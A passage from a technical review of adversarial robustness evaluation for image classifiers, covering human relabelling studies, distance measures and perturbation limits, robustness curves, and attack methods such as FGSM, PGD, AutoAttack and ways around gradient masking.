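If every permitted change preserves the correct label, low clean error doesn't have to conflict with low adversarial error, since both errors are zero for a classifier that is right on every input. Liu also states the same bound for one set of label-preserving changes, but it can't hold there in general because that perfect classifier would violate it. Two classifiers can still rank differently on the two measures. For example, one may rely on a faint texture that an attacker can erase, while the other relies on a shape that is harder to change but less informative.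 The difference comes from those classifiers and their training, and a better classifier might do well on both measures.

Liu also derives a formula for the conflict. Let A be clean accuracy, A* the fraction of inputs on which the prediction stays the same after the change, and Ã the accuracy on the changed inputs, measured against the original labels. Then

Ã = A(2A* − 1) + (1 − A*).

If A* is below one half, the factor 2A* − 1 is negative, and Liu concludes that higher accuracy then lowers robust accuracy.

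Liu states the formula for any number of classes, assuming that all classes are equally common both in the data and among the predictions, but these assumptions are not enough. The right-hand side equals A·A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*), which is the fraction of inputs that were right and stayed the same plus the fraction that were wrong and changed. A wrong answer that changes must become right when there are two classes, but with ten it can also become one of eight other wrong answers. The product A·A* also requires that right and wrong answers be equally likely to change.

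Random noise might come close to satisfying that requirement, but an attacker has every reason to violate it. Take 100 inputs from two equally common classes, of which the classifier gets 90 right, and a change that alters 30 predictions. If the change hits right and wrong answers at the same rate, it ruins 27 and repairs 3, which leaves 66 correct, as the formula predicts. An attacker who wants errors spends all 30 on inputs that were right and leaves 60 correct. For an attacker who never repairs a mistake, the relation is

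Ã = A + A* − 1,

and Liu's formula is too high by 2(1 − A)(1 − A*). The conclusion about the conflict disappears too. At any fixed A*, one more point of clean accuracy now gives one more point of robust accuracy.

### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues tested how often permitted changes alter the label that people give, using MNIST, where the usual limits on the attacker are loose. They looked for changes that make people see a different digit while the classifier's output stays the same, and they call the results invariance-based adversarial examples. The 768 inputs in the ten-bit example for which the classifier still output 0 are of this kind. The output on each is an error under the error-region definition but is recorded as correct under the corrupted-instance definition.

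For each of 100 random test digits, a program looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the test digit towards it as far as the limit permitted. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

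| Limit on the change | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel moves by at most 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Each pixel moves by at most 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

When the program could change only a small number of pixels, but each by any amount, 55% of its attempts succeeded, with about 26 of the 784 pixels changed on average. All the evaluators agreed on the labels of 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two, so the relabelling is not a sign of carelessness.

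One classifier came with a proof that at least 87% of test digits keep their original label under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, but it agreed with the people on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand. The proof is sound, but for many of these images it guarantees a label that people consider wrong.

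Classifiers that resisted ordinary attacks agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. On the program's relabelled digits at a limit of 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time and five robust models between 8% and 27%. The model at 8% had a measured robust accuracy of 60% at the same limit. The agreement rates are based on only about 37 images, so small differences among the robust models mean little, but the gap between them and the undefended network is large. The gap grew steadily when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against increasingly strong attacks. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training narrowed the gap but did not close it.

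Ordinary test images don't reveal this failure, probably because MNIST's digits are centred and cleaned up, and altered digits like these hardly ever occur among them. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example of a feature that works only in such a collection. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well and remains predictive under changes of 0.4 per pixel, although nobody would define an 8 that way.

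### Photographs that people relabel

A limit of 0.4 is a large part of the brightness scale. The limits used for colour photographs are usually much smaller, such as the common CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues expected the problem to appear on other images once researchers could train strongly robust classifiers for them. Four years later, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported evidence that the problem had appeared.

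A research team trained a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, the best at the time. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the network misclassified, and marked each answer as high or low confidence. Afterwards the three people labelled the unaltered versions. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images, and at least 21% lower for each person.

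Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and the altered picture seemed to show an object of another class, while the rest showed nothing clear.

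Removing the invalid images from the test set raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, so the adversarial error rate falls from 26.3% to 20.5%. The correction would be smaller under the error-region definition. An image that shows nothing clear has no correct label. If the majority's answer is the correct label, only the 39% change from errors to correct answers, which is about 284 images, or 2.8 percentage points.

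The researchers also estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked images, close to the level at which their extrapolations for ever larger networks flatten out. This estimate is weaker than it looks because it rests on an untested assumption that people would correctly label all 7,371 images the network got right. Those images would include any on which the attack changed people's answer but not the network's. The estimate also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network, and an attack aimed at people might fool them more often.

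Another weakness is that there were only three human raters, all researchers on the project. They also saw the attacked images first, so they may have found the clean versions easier partly because they had already seen something similar. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and have put some of the images online as a public quiz. Other work they cite supports the basic finding. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that small changes can mislead people on larger photographs too, and more easily when the attacked network is robust. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that images altered to attack networks without robust training misled people only when they had little time to look.

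At 8/255, label changes account for a modest part of the measured error on CIFAR-10. Even after the correction, this network fails on about a fifth of the images that people can still recognise. Its clean accuracy is also about six points below the best ordinary networks, which get nearly every test image right. Label changes are probably too rare at this strength to explain that gap, so the conflict in the toy example is at most part of the reason.

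### Why testers keep the original label

The error-region definition is better in principle, but testers can seldom apply it. Wang and colleagues note that an altered input usually has no label of its own, which is also why Liu uses the original label. Someone would have to label every altered image, including the intermediate ones, because an attacker searching for a point in the error region needs the correct label of each candidate, and a standard attack tries thousands of candidates per image. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by reusing labels from existing digits, but their method took minutes per image and works only where comparing images pixel by pixel makes sense.

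Keeping the original label requires no relabeling and gives every tester who uses the same test set the same label. It is safest where the attack guarantees that the label stays correct, as when an attacker pads a malicious PDF file with empty objects. For images, that guarantee depends on keeping the perturbation limit ε small.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping from the benchmark the images that an attack can make invalid. But their list comes from one attack on one network, and an attack on another network would produce different images. For each new evaluation, a tester can instead check whether the original labels are still correct by showing people a random sample of the altered images, including those that the classifier labelled correctly. If they confirm the original label for all images in a sample of 300, people would probably relabel fewer than 1% of the altered images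 overall.

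## Attack strength and the distance it is measured in

The original label is safe to use only when ε is small, but whether 0.3 is small depends on how the tester measures distance. The ten-point example had only one number to change, so the distance was obvious. An image has hundreds or thousands of values, and testers combine the changes in several ways. Papers often call ε the perturbation budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses "attack strength" for the number of steps or queries an attack takes, not for ε.

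### Four measures of distance

Take a patch of nine grey pixels in three columns, with brightness 0.2 in the left column, 0.5 in the middle and 0.8 on the right, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker changes some of the pixels. The usual measures of the total change are:

- ℓ∞ (read "l-infinity"), the largest change to any single value
- ℓ2, the square root of the summed squared changes
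- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes
- ℓ0, the number of values that change at all

| Change to the patch | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine pixels brighten by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Four darker pixels brighten by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| One dark pixel brightens by 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 permits only the first change. An ℓ1 limit of 0.7 permits only the last, as does an ℓ0 limit of 1, which would also let that pixel become fully white. In general, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits allow small changes spread over the whole image, while ℓ1 and ℓ0 limits suit an attacker who concentrates on a few pixels.

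*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary of a linear classifier. The distance is the gap between the weighted sum w · x and the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute weights in ℓ∞, the square root of the summed squared weights in ℓ2, or the largest absolute weight in ℓ1. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and a gap of 0.784, the same image is 0.01 from the boundary in ℓ∞, 0.28 in ℓ2 and 7.84 in ℓ1. Because no pixel can change by more than 1, an attacker must change at least eight pixels to reach the boundary.

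### The usual limits for images

Testers commonly use an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on MNIST. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, uses limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues add an ℓ1 limit of 12 on CIFAR-10, enough to turn four pixels from black to white.

Each of the two RobustBench limits on CIFAR-10 allows some changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ limit allows, gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. But the ℓ2 limit lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

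A classifier can do well against attacks limited under one distance measure and badly against attacks limited under another. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Its robust accuracy was 66.5% at the usual ℓ∞ limit but only 9.1% at the ℓ1 limit. A network trained against ℓ1 attacks scored 35.5% at the ℓ∞ limit and 52.0% at the ℓ1 limit.

Little has been published to justify these particular numbers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took them from earlier papers for *RobustBench* and say that earlier researchers chose them so that the correct label should stay the same. Risse and colleagues knew of no published reasons for the exact values. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* lists 8/255 as the intended limit of two well-known methods, PGD-AT and TRADES, which train networks on attacked images. According to Croce and colleagues,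 researchers then regularly tried new attacks on the public networks from those two projects. Anyone who wanted comparable results had to use the same limit, which is probably how it became standard. On ImageNet, several older defences in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* aimed at 16/255, four times the current limit.

Software defaults also keep conventional attack strengths in use. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) ran four attacks at ε = 8/255 because that was the default in its attack library, and it lists not varying ε as one of its limitations.

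All these limits assume brightness values from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, the CIFAR-10 limits become 8 and 127.5. Some networks take inputs from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so an ε of 0.3 there permits half as much real change as it does on MNIST. Readers can't tell how much change "ε = 0.3" permits unless the paper also gives the scale.

Image size also affects ℓ2 distance. Changing every value by the same amount gives an ℓ2 distance seven times as large for a 224 by 224 colour image as for a CIFAR-10 image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* therefore divides the ℓ2 distance by the square root of the number of values when it compares ImageNet models with different input sizes. Its limit of √0.001 corresponds to a change of about 0.03 per value for an image of any size.

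### Error as a function of ε

The error rate under the best attack cannot fall as ε grows, because every input that counts as an error at one ε also counts as an error at every larger ε. For example, if a change of size 0.05 causes an error, an attacker allowed changes of up to 0.1 can still use it. Under a weaker attack the error rate can fall, as it did with the shifts to the right in the ten-point example.

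A tester can plot the adversarial error rate against ε for a fixed measure of distance, as *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed. Let dᵢ be the minimal adversarial distance of input i, which is zero if the classifier is already wrong. Under the best attack,

AdvErr(ε) = #{i : dᵢ ≤ ε}/n.

The curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of the minimal adversarial distance, giving the fraction of inputs whose distance is ε or less. For the ten points, the distances in increasing order are 0, 0.05, 0.08, 0.25, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The curve starts at the clean error of 1/10 and rises by 1/10 at each of the other distances, reaching 10/10 when ε is 1. The step at 0.08 comes just after 0.08, since an input at exactly 0 still gets the label 0. For the distribution behind the ten points, the steps average out to the straight line 0.1 + 0.9ε.

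Sutton and colleagues plot a similar curve for their gradient attack, but they count only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack. Their curve shows the attack success rate, so it starts at zero instead of at the clean error.

An attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error gives the whole curve of error rate against ε in one run, because the tester can sort the distances it finds. Attacks with a fixed ε must be run again for each point on the curve. Carlini and colleagues suggest reducing this computation by using binary search to find the smallest successful ε for each input.

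### Classifiers that change places

The earlier section compared the original ten-point classifier, whose boundary is at 0, with one whose boundary is at −0.14. Their curves cross several times.

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0 | 1/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 5/10 |
| Boundary at −0.14 | 2/10 | 2/10 | 4/10 | 4/10 |

Testing only at ε = 0.1 or 0.3 would favor the second classifier, while testing only at 0 or 0.2 would favor the first. This disagreement is mostly luck, because there are only ten inputs. On the distribution they were drawn from, the second classifier's true adversarial error at ε = 0.1 is 20.6%, against 19% for the first, and it does no better than the first until ε reaches 0.86. A crossing between two error curves is evidence of a real change in ranking only if it is larger than the sampling error.

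Risse and colleagues found crossings that pass this test. They attacked small networks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with these adversarial error rates:

| ℓ∞ limit | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on a provable bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% |

Adversarial training means training on attacked images. Training for the network in the last column instead reduces a provable upper bound on the loss within the permitted region. Compared with adversarial training, this network is 5 points worse at 1/255 and 11 points better at 4/255, and the standard error of each rate is at most half a point. All three limits on the size of the change are common in the literature. The rates come from actual attacks, which may have missed harmful changes more often on one network than on another, but the difference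 would have to be large to produce a reversal of this size.

Some published crossings matter less because few users would choose a classifier for its performance at such large limits. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, TRADES beats PGD-AT at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 but loses to it at 0.15. The second limit is nearly five times 8/255, and Carlini and colleagues say that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

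Scionis and colleagues compared two larger CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ2 attacks. At the usual limit of 0.5, the first had a robust accuracy of 71.1% and the second 58.9%. At a larger limit, the second had the higher robust accuracy, and the area under its whole robust accuracy curve was slightly larger. They also found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking as the ℓ2 limit varied. Some of that movement probably comes from very small or very large limits, where many classifiers have similar scores and a small difference can move a classifier several places.

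Error at a single ε also doesn't show how quickly a classifier fails as ε grows. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) gives an extreme example in which two classifiers both have a robust accuracy of 0% at the limit, although one withstands every change just below it and the other withstands almost none. Training can create the opposite problem by pushing the decision boundary just past the tested ε. Risse and colleagues found a possible sign of this on MNIST, where the error curve of one network changed slope at about the ε used in its training.

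Reporting results at a second or third ε helps, but it doesn't guarantee that classifiers would rank the same way at other values. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of ε values with no values in common, there is a distribution and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier has the lower adversarial error at every value on the first list and the other has the lower error at every value on the second. Real classifiers are unlikely to show such an extreme reversal. Still, 12 of the 22 robustness papers they examined from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results at a single ε.

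Some scores average over a range of attack strengths instead of using one ε. Scionis and colleagues use the area under the curve, and *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) averages the classifier's confidence on worst-case inputs. But an average can't show whether a classifier is strong against small changes or large ones, and a user may care about only one of those.

### Checks on a measured curve

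A tester can check the curve for some mistakes without knowing the true error rate. The curve should start at the clean error. If it doesn't, the tester probably used different test inputs for the two measurements or counted only the inputs that the classifier initially got right.

The error rate should also never fall as ε grows. If it does, the attack missed a harmful change at the larger ε that it had found at the smaller one, so the error rate measured at the larger ε is too low. For a classifier that uses random numbers, however, a small dip may be noise. The tester can carry successful inputs over from smaller limits, which removes the dip but does not improve the attack. Curves built from minimal distances cannot dip because they count how many distances are at most ε, so this check cannot detect a weak attack from those curves.

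At a large enough limit, any classifier fails. If pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes the true error rate is at least 90%. At a limit of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so the rate is 100% unless the classifier gives every image the same label, in which case it is 90% at every limit.

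The original evaluation of AI-Guardian, a published defence for image classifiers, failed these checks. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) points out that the attack success rate fell in places as ε grew in every plot of one figure. According to the original evaluation, attacks also could not exceed 30% success at an ℓ∞ limit of 2.0, which is twice the whole brightness range. A new attack with a limit of only 0.25 made the classifier give the attacker's chosen wrong label more than 90% of the time and reduced its accuracy to 0%, which showed that the original attacks were at fault.

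Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that accuracy fell steadily with ε for its two networks and reached zero when the attack had no limit. This shows that the attack works to some extent, but it could still miss many harmful changes at moderate ε. In *DRIFT* (2025), robust accuracy also falls as expected, from 76.1% at 2/255 to 58.6% at 20/255. However, the attack did not take the defence into account, and the paper treats these figures as upper limits on robustness. The curve also stops far below ε = 0.5, where the classifier would have to fail, so readers cannot apply the last check.

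### Who chooses the limit

Attackers often try to keep the change invisible, but none of the four measures tracks human vision closely. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows an altered photograph in which the change follows the smooth areas of the image. This change is larger than a standard attack's, yet it remains invisible even under magnification.

Another aim is to keep the correct label, which allows visible changes. To find an upper limit, Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images with different labels. It was 0.88 in a sample of MNIST, 0.27 in CIFAR-10 and 0.07 in a collection of German traffic signs. Accuracy and robustness must conflict from half this distance, not from the full distance as they claim, because the image midway between the two can have only one label, so the classifier must fail on one of the original images. For the traffic signs,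 half the distance is about 9/255, just above the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

A limit below this point is not necessarily safe, because an attacker can create images that lie between the ones in the dataset. On MNIST, the conflict between existing images starts at 0.44, but Tramèr and colleagues got people to relabel about a fifth of the digits with changes of at most 0.3.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) sets its range of ε partly by how classifiers perform. The smallest ε barely reduces the accuracy of an adversarially trained network, and the largest is the point where that network's accuracy falls below 25% or the images start to confuse people. This keeps the test from being too easy or impossible, and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) picks its ℓ1 limits for robust networks in a similar way. However, better training methods would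 change the range even if the attacker's abilities stayed the same.

For security purposes, the limit should describe what an attacker can do. The phishing attackers in NIST's example cropped and masked images, which can produce very large changes under all four measures. In practice, the developers of a defence usually set the limit, because Carlini and colleagues ask other researchers to stay within the limit claimed for the defence. An attack that needs a larger ε may be useful research, but it does not refute the claim. Publishing the whole curve lets readers who face a different attacker choose a different point on it.

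### Inputs other than images

Nearly every small change to a photograph gives another valid photograph, but the same isn't true of malware or tabular data (rows of named features, such as loan applications).

Carlini and colleagues suggest using ℓ0 distance for features that can only be 0 or 1. An ℓ∞ limit below 1 would permit no change, and a limit of 1 would permit every change, so the error curve would have a single jump. With ℓ0, the tester can measure how many features the attacker has to flip.

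A sensible distance measure can still allow impossible changes and exclude easy ones. Suppose a lender's classifier uses the number of missed payments, from 0 to 4, and the current account balance, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 allows an applicant to erase a fifth of a missed payment, which is impossible. It excludes raising the balance from nearly nothing to the top of the scale, which the applicant could easily do by borrowing money from a friend for a day, without becoming any more likely to repay the loan.

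The same mismatch appears in the attack on the PDF detector, where harmless padding changes the feature counts a lot but deleting one necessary object barely changes them. Attackers also usually edit the file rather than set its features directly, and one edit can change several features at once.

A tester can handle such cases by replacing the distance limit with a list of permitted actions. An input then counts as an error if some sequence of permitted actions makes the classifier wrong. For the PDF attack, the horizontal axis of the curve could be the maximum number of objects the attacker may add. Under the best attack, the error rate still cannot fall as this limit rises, because an attacker who may add 200 objects can also add only 100. But the error rate need not reach 100%, because adding objects cannot turn a file into an arbitrary other file. A detector that relies only on features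 the attacker cannot change would keep its clean error rate at every point on the curve.

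## Attack method and why a measured rate is a lower bound

A limit on the change determines which altered inputs an attacker may use, but there are too many for a tester to check. With 8-bit colour values and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, each value has up to 17 permitted settings, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17^3,072 permitted versions. The tester instead runs an attack method that examines a few hundred or a few thousand of them and may miss one that the classifier gets wrong.

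### Why an attack can only undercount

For a labelled input (x, y), let h be 1 if at least one permitted change makes the classifier wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let e be 1 if the change that attack A returns makes the classifier wrong, and 0 otherwise. Whenever e is 1, the attack has produced a harmful permitted change, so h is also 1. This means that e ≤ h for every input. Averaging both sides over the distribution D gives

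P[f(A(f, x, ε)) ≠ y] ≤ P[there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y].

The left side is the expected adversarial error rate under attack A, and the right side is the true adversarial error. The argument doesn't depend on how A works, so any attack that stays within the limit gives a lower bound on the true error and an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A programming mistake that lets a pixel move by more than ε, or above full brightness, invalidates these bounds, so testers should measure the size of every change after the attack.

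Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the classifier's obscurity to the attack:

obscurity = true adversarial error − expected error rate under the attack.

Obscurity is the probability that a random input has a harmful change that the attack misses. High obscurity can make a classifier look robust. Suppose one classifier has a true adversarial error of 50% and an obscurity of 5 percentage points, while another has a true error of 90% and an obscurity of 60 points. Their expected measured error rates under the attack are 45% and 30%, so the second classifier looks more robust even though its true error is higher.

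A measured rate also contains sampling error, because the tester uses a finite number of inputs:

measured rate = true adversarial error − obscurity + sampling error.

The ten-point example shows both effects. At ε = 0.1, the true adversarial error on the distribution behind the points is 19%. An attack that shifts every input to the right misses the correctly labelled inputs just above zero, which make up 4.5% of the distribution, so its expected rate is 14.5%. Its measured rate on the ten points is 2/10, or 20%. Sampling error therefore adds 5.5 points, which puts the measured rate slightly above the true error even though the attack is weak.

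A larger test set reduces the sampling error but doesn't reveal the successful changes that the attack fails to find. These misses can only make the measured rate too low, so a measured rate of 30% on 1,000 random inputs supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at least about 27.6%. It gives no similar upper bound, which would require a proof that, for some of the inputs, no permitted change causes an error.

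### One gradient-sign step

The attack that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used on handwritten digits is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

For example, a classifier with two features might compute the score s = 3x₁ − x₂ and answer 1 when s is positive and 0 otherwise. The input (0.4, 0.6) has the correct label 1 and a score of 0.6, so the classifier classifies it correctly. The classifier gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 0.646, and the loss −log p is 0.437. The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is −(1 − p) times the weights (3, −1), or about (−1.06, 0.35).

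FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, (−1, +1). With ε = 0.2, it lowers the first feature and raises the second, which gives (0.2, 0.8). The score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the classifier outputs 0, and the loss rises to 0.798.

The FGSM step reduced the score by 0.2 × (3 + 1) = 0.8, the most that any change within the ℓ∞ limit could achieve. If FGSM fails on an input to this classifier, no other permitted change would work, so FGSM does not underestimate the classifier's adversarial error rate.

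This guarantee no longer holds when the gradient changes between the original input and the edge of the permitted region. Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and is correct everywhere from −1 to 1 except between 0.3 and 0.6. Starting from 0 with ε = 1, FGSM jumps to 1 or −1 and misses the errors in between. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best adversarial input.

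Networks can also learn to defeat FGSM specifically. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes networks trained on FGSM images that resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones, even though a white-box attacker has more information. Training had made the gradient at the original image a poor guide to which changes would cause errors, but those changes still existed. The RAND-FGSM variant avoids this problem by taking a small random step before computing the gradient.

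### Many steps and many starts

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single jump with many small steps. For an ℓ∞ limit, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any value that has gone too far back to the nearest permitted one. On the two-feature classifier with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, four steps take the input from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.8). A fifth would reach (0.15, 0.85), and the projection returns it to (0.2, 0.8).

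PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface. It can still get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change to the input lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. Testers therefore start it at several random points within the permitted region and count an error if any run succeeds.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the region, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better points than PGD.

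The experiment shows that more restarts of the same attack would add little on those networks. But 100,000 runs that all follow the same gradient can all miss the same adversarial examples, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its published robust accuracy was 47.04%, and the much broader AutoAttack later reduced it to 44.04%.

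### The four parts of AutoAttack

PGD requires the tester to choose a step size and a loss, and Croce and Hein identified both choices as common causes of failed evaluations. Auto-PGD, the first part of their AutoAttack suite, sets the step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε, which can cross the whole permitted region, and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the loss rose in fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check, or if the best loss has stopped improving, the attack halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. Each move also includes part of the previous one, which helps the attack keep its direction.

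The second part changes the loss, because the usual one, −log p, fails when a classifier is extremely confident. Multiplying both weights of the two-feature classifier by 100 doesn't change its answer on any input, so its true adversarial error stays the same. But the score of (0.4, 0.6) becomes 60, and 1 − p is about 10⁻²⁶. A program that stores p to 16 digits rounds it to exactly 1 and gets a gradient of zero, so FGSM doesn't change the input.

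Croce and Hein found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing its class scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, was enough to make PGD much more effective. Their own remedy is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, where "logits" are the class scores:

DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

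If the correct class scores 10 and the next two classes score 7 and 2, DLR is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 2) = −3/8. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to make the classifier predict each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, one at a time. On one CIFAR-10 network, targeting particular classes lowered the measured robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. Neither version works with only two classes, because the untargeted formula needs at least three scores and the targeted formula needs at least four.

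Changing the loss strengthened the attack more than automating the step size did. Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy under the best standard setting of PGD was 54.84% with the usual loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. Auto-PGD, which sets the step size automatically, lowered these averages to 54.00% and 48.53%.

FAB, the third part, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. It uses gradients of the class scores instead of the loss, so it can continue when the loss gradient vanishes.

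Square Attack, the fourth part, uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradients are zero or point in the wrong direction. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image, compares the resulting scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three CIFAR-10 networks against each part. The third network uses k-Winners-Take-All, a defence by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero.

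| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, as one would expect if there is little left to find. On the second, the attack with the usual loss misses nearly all the harmful changes. On the third, FAB finds none, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, does best. Other attacks still succeed on some images where Square Attack fails, so counting an image as an error if any attack succeeds on it lowers the accuracy by another two points.

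### Why gradients fail, and how attackers get around it

Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial inputs exist. The two-feature classifier with enlarged weights is a simple example. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design necessarily produces gradient masking. They distinguished three causes: steps that have no useful gradient, randomness, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

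Rounding is an example of a step with no useful gradient. Suppose the original two-feature classifier first rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to (0.4, 0.6) doesn't alter the rounded values, so the gradient is zero. To get around this, the attacker still rounds when computing the classifier's answer, but replaces rounding with a smooth function of slope 1 when computing the gradient. This restores the gradient (−1.06, 0.35), and one step again reaches (0.2, 0.8). Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. In their experiments, using the smooth function for both computations worked much less well or not at all, because the attack then targeted a different classifier.

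Gradient-free search does not compute derivatives. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which picks +1 or −1 at random for each feature, moves the input by δ in that direction and in the opposite one, and compares the two scores. On the rounded classifier with δ = 0.1, the direction (1, 1) gives scores of 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing their difference by 2δ gives 2, so the estimated gradient of the score is (2, 2). The direction (1, −1) gives scores of 1.0 and 0.2 and an estimate of (4, −4). The two estimates average to (3, −1), which equals the classifier's weights. With δ = 0.01, rounding would hide the change in score and both estimates would be zero.

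SPSA estimates the gradient by changing the image in random directions, and it needs many directions per step because an image has thousands of values. On an undefended ImageNet network, it reduced accuracy from 75% to 29% with 256 directions per step, to 2% with 2,048 and to 0% with 8,192. A tester who stopped at 256 would have wrongly concluded that the network had some robustness.

If a classifier uses random numbers, the gradient from one run may not help the attacker on the next. The attacker can compute the gradient for many random draws and follow the average, a method known as Expectation over Transformation. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. The defence's developers had tested it with a single gradient step.

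Defences that repeatedly adjust an image before classifying it involve long computations. The attacker can replace the adjustment with a differentiable substitute, or search only among images that the adjustment would leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call the second approach reparameterization.

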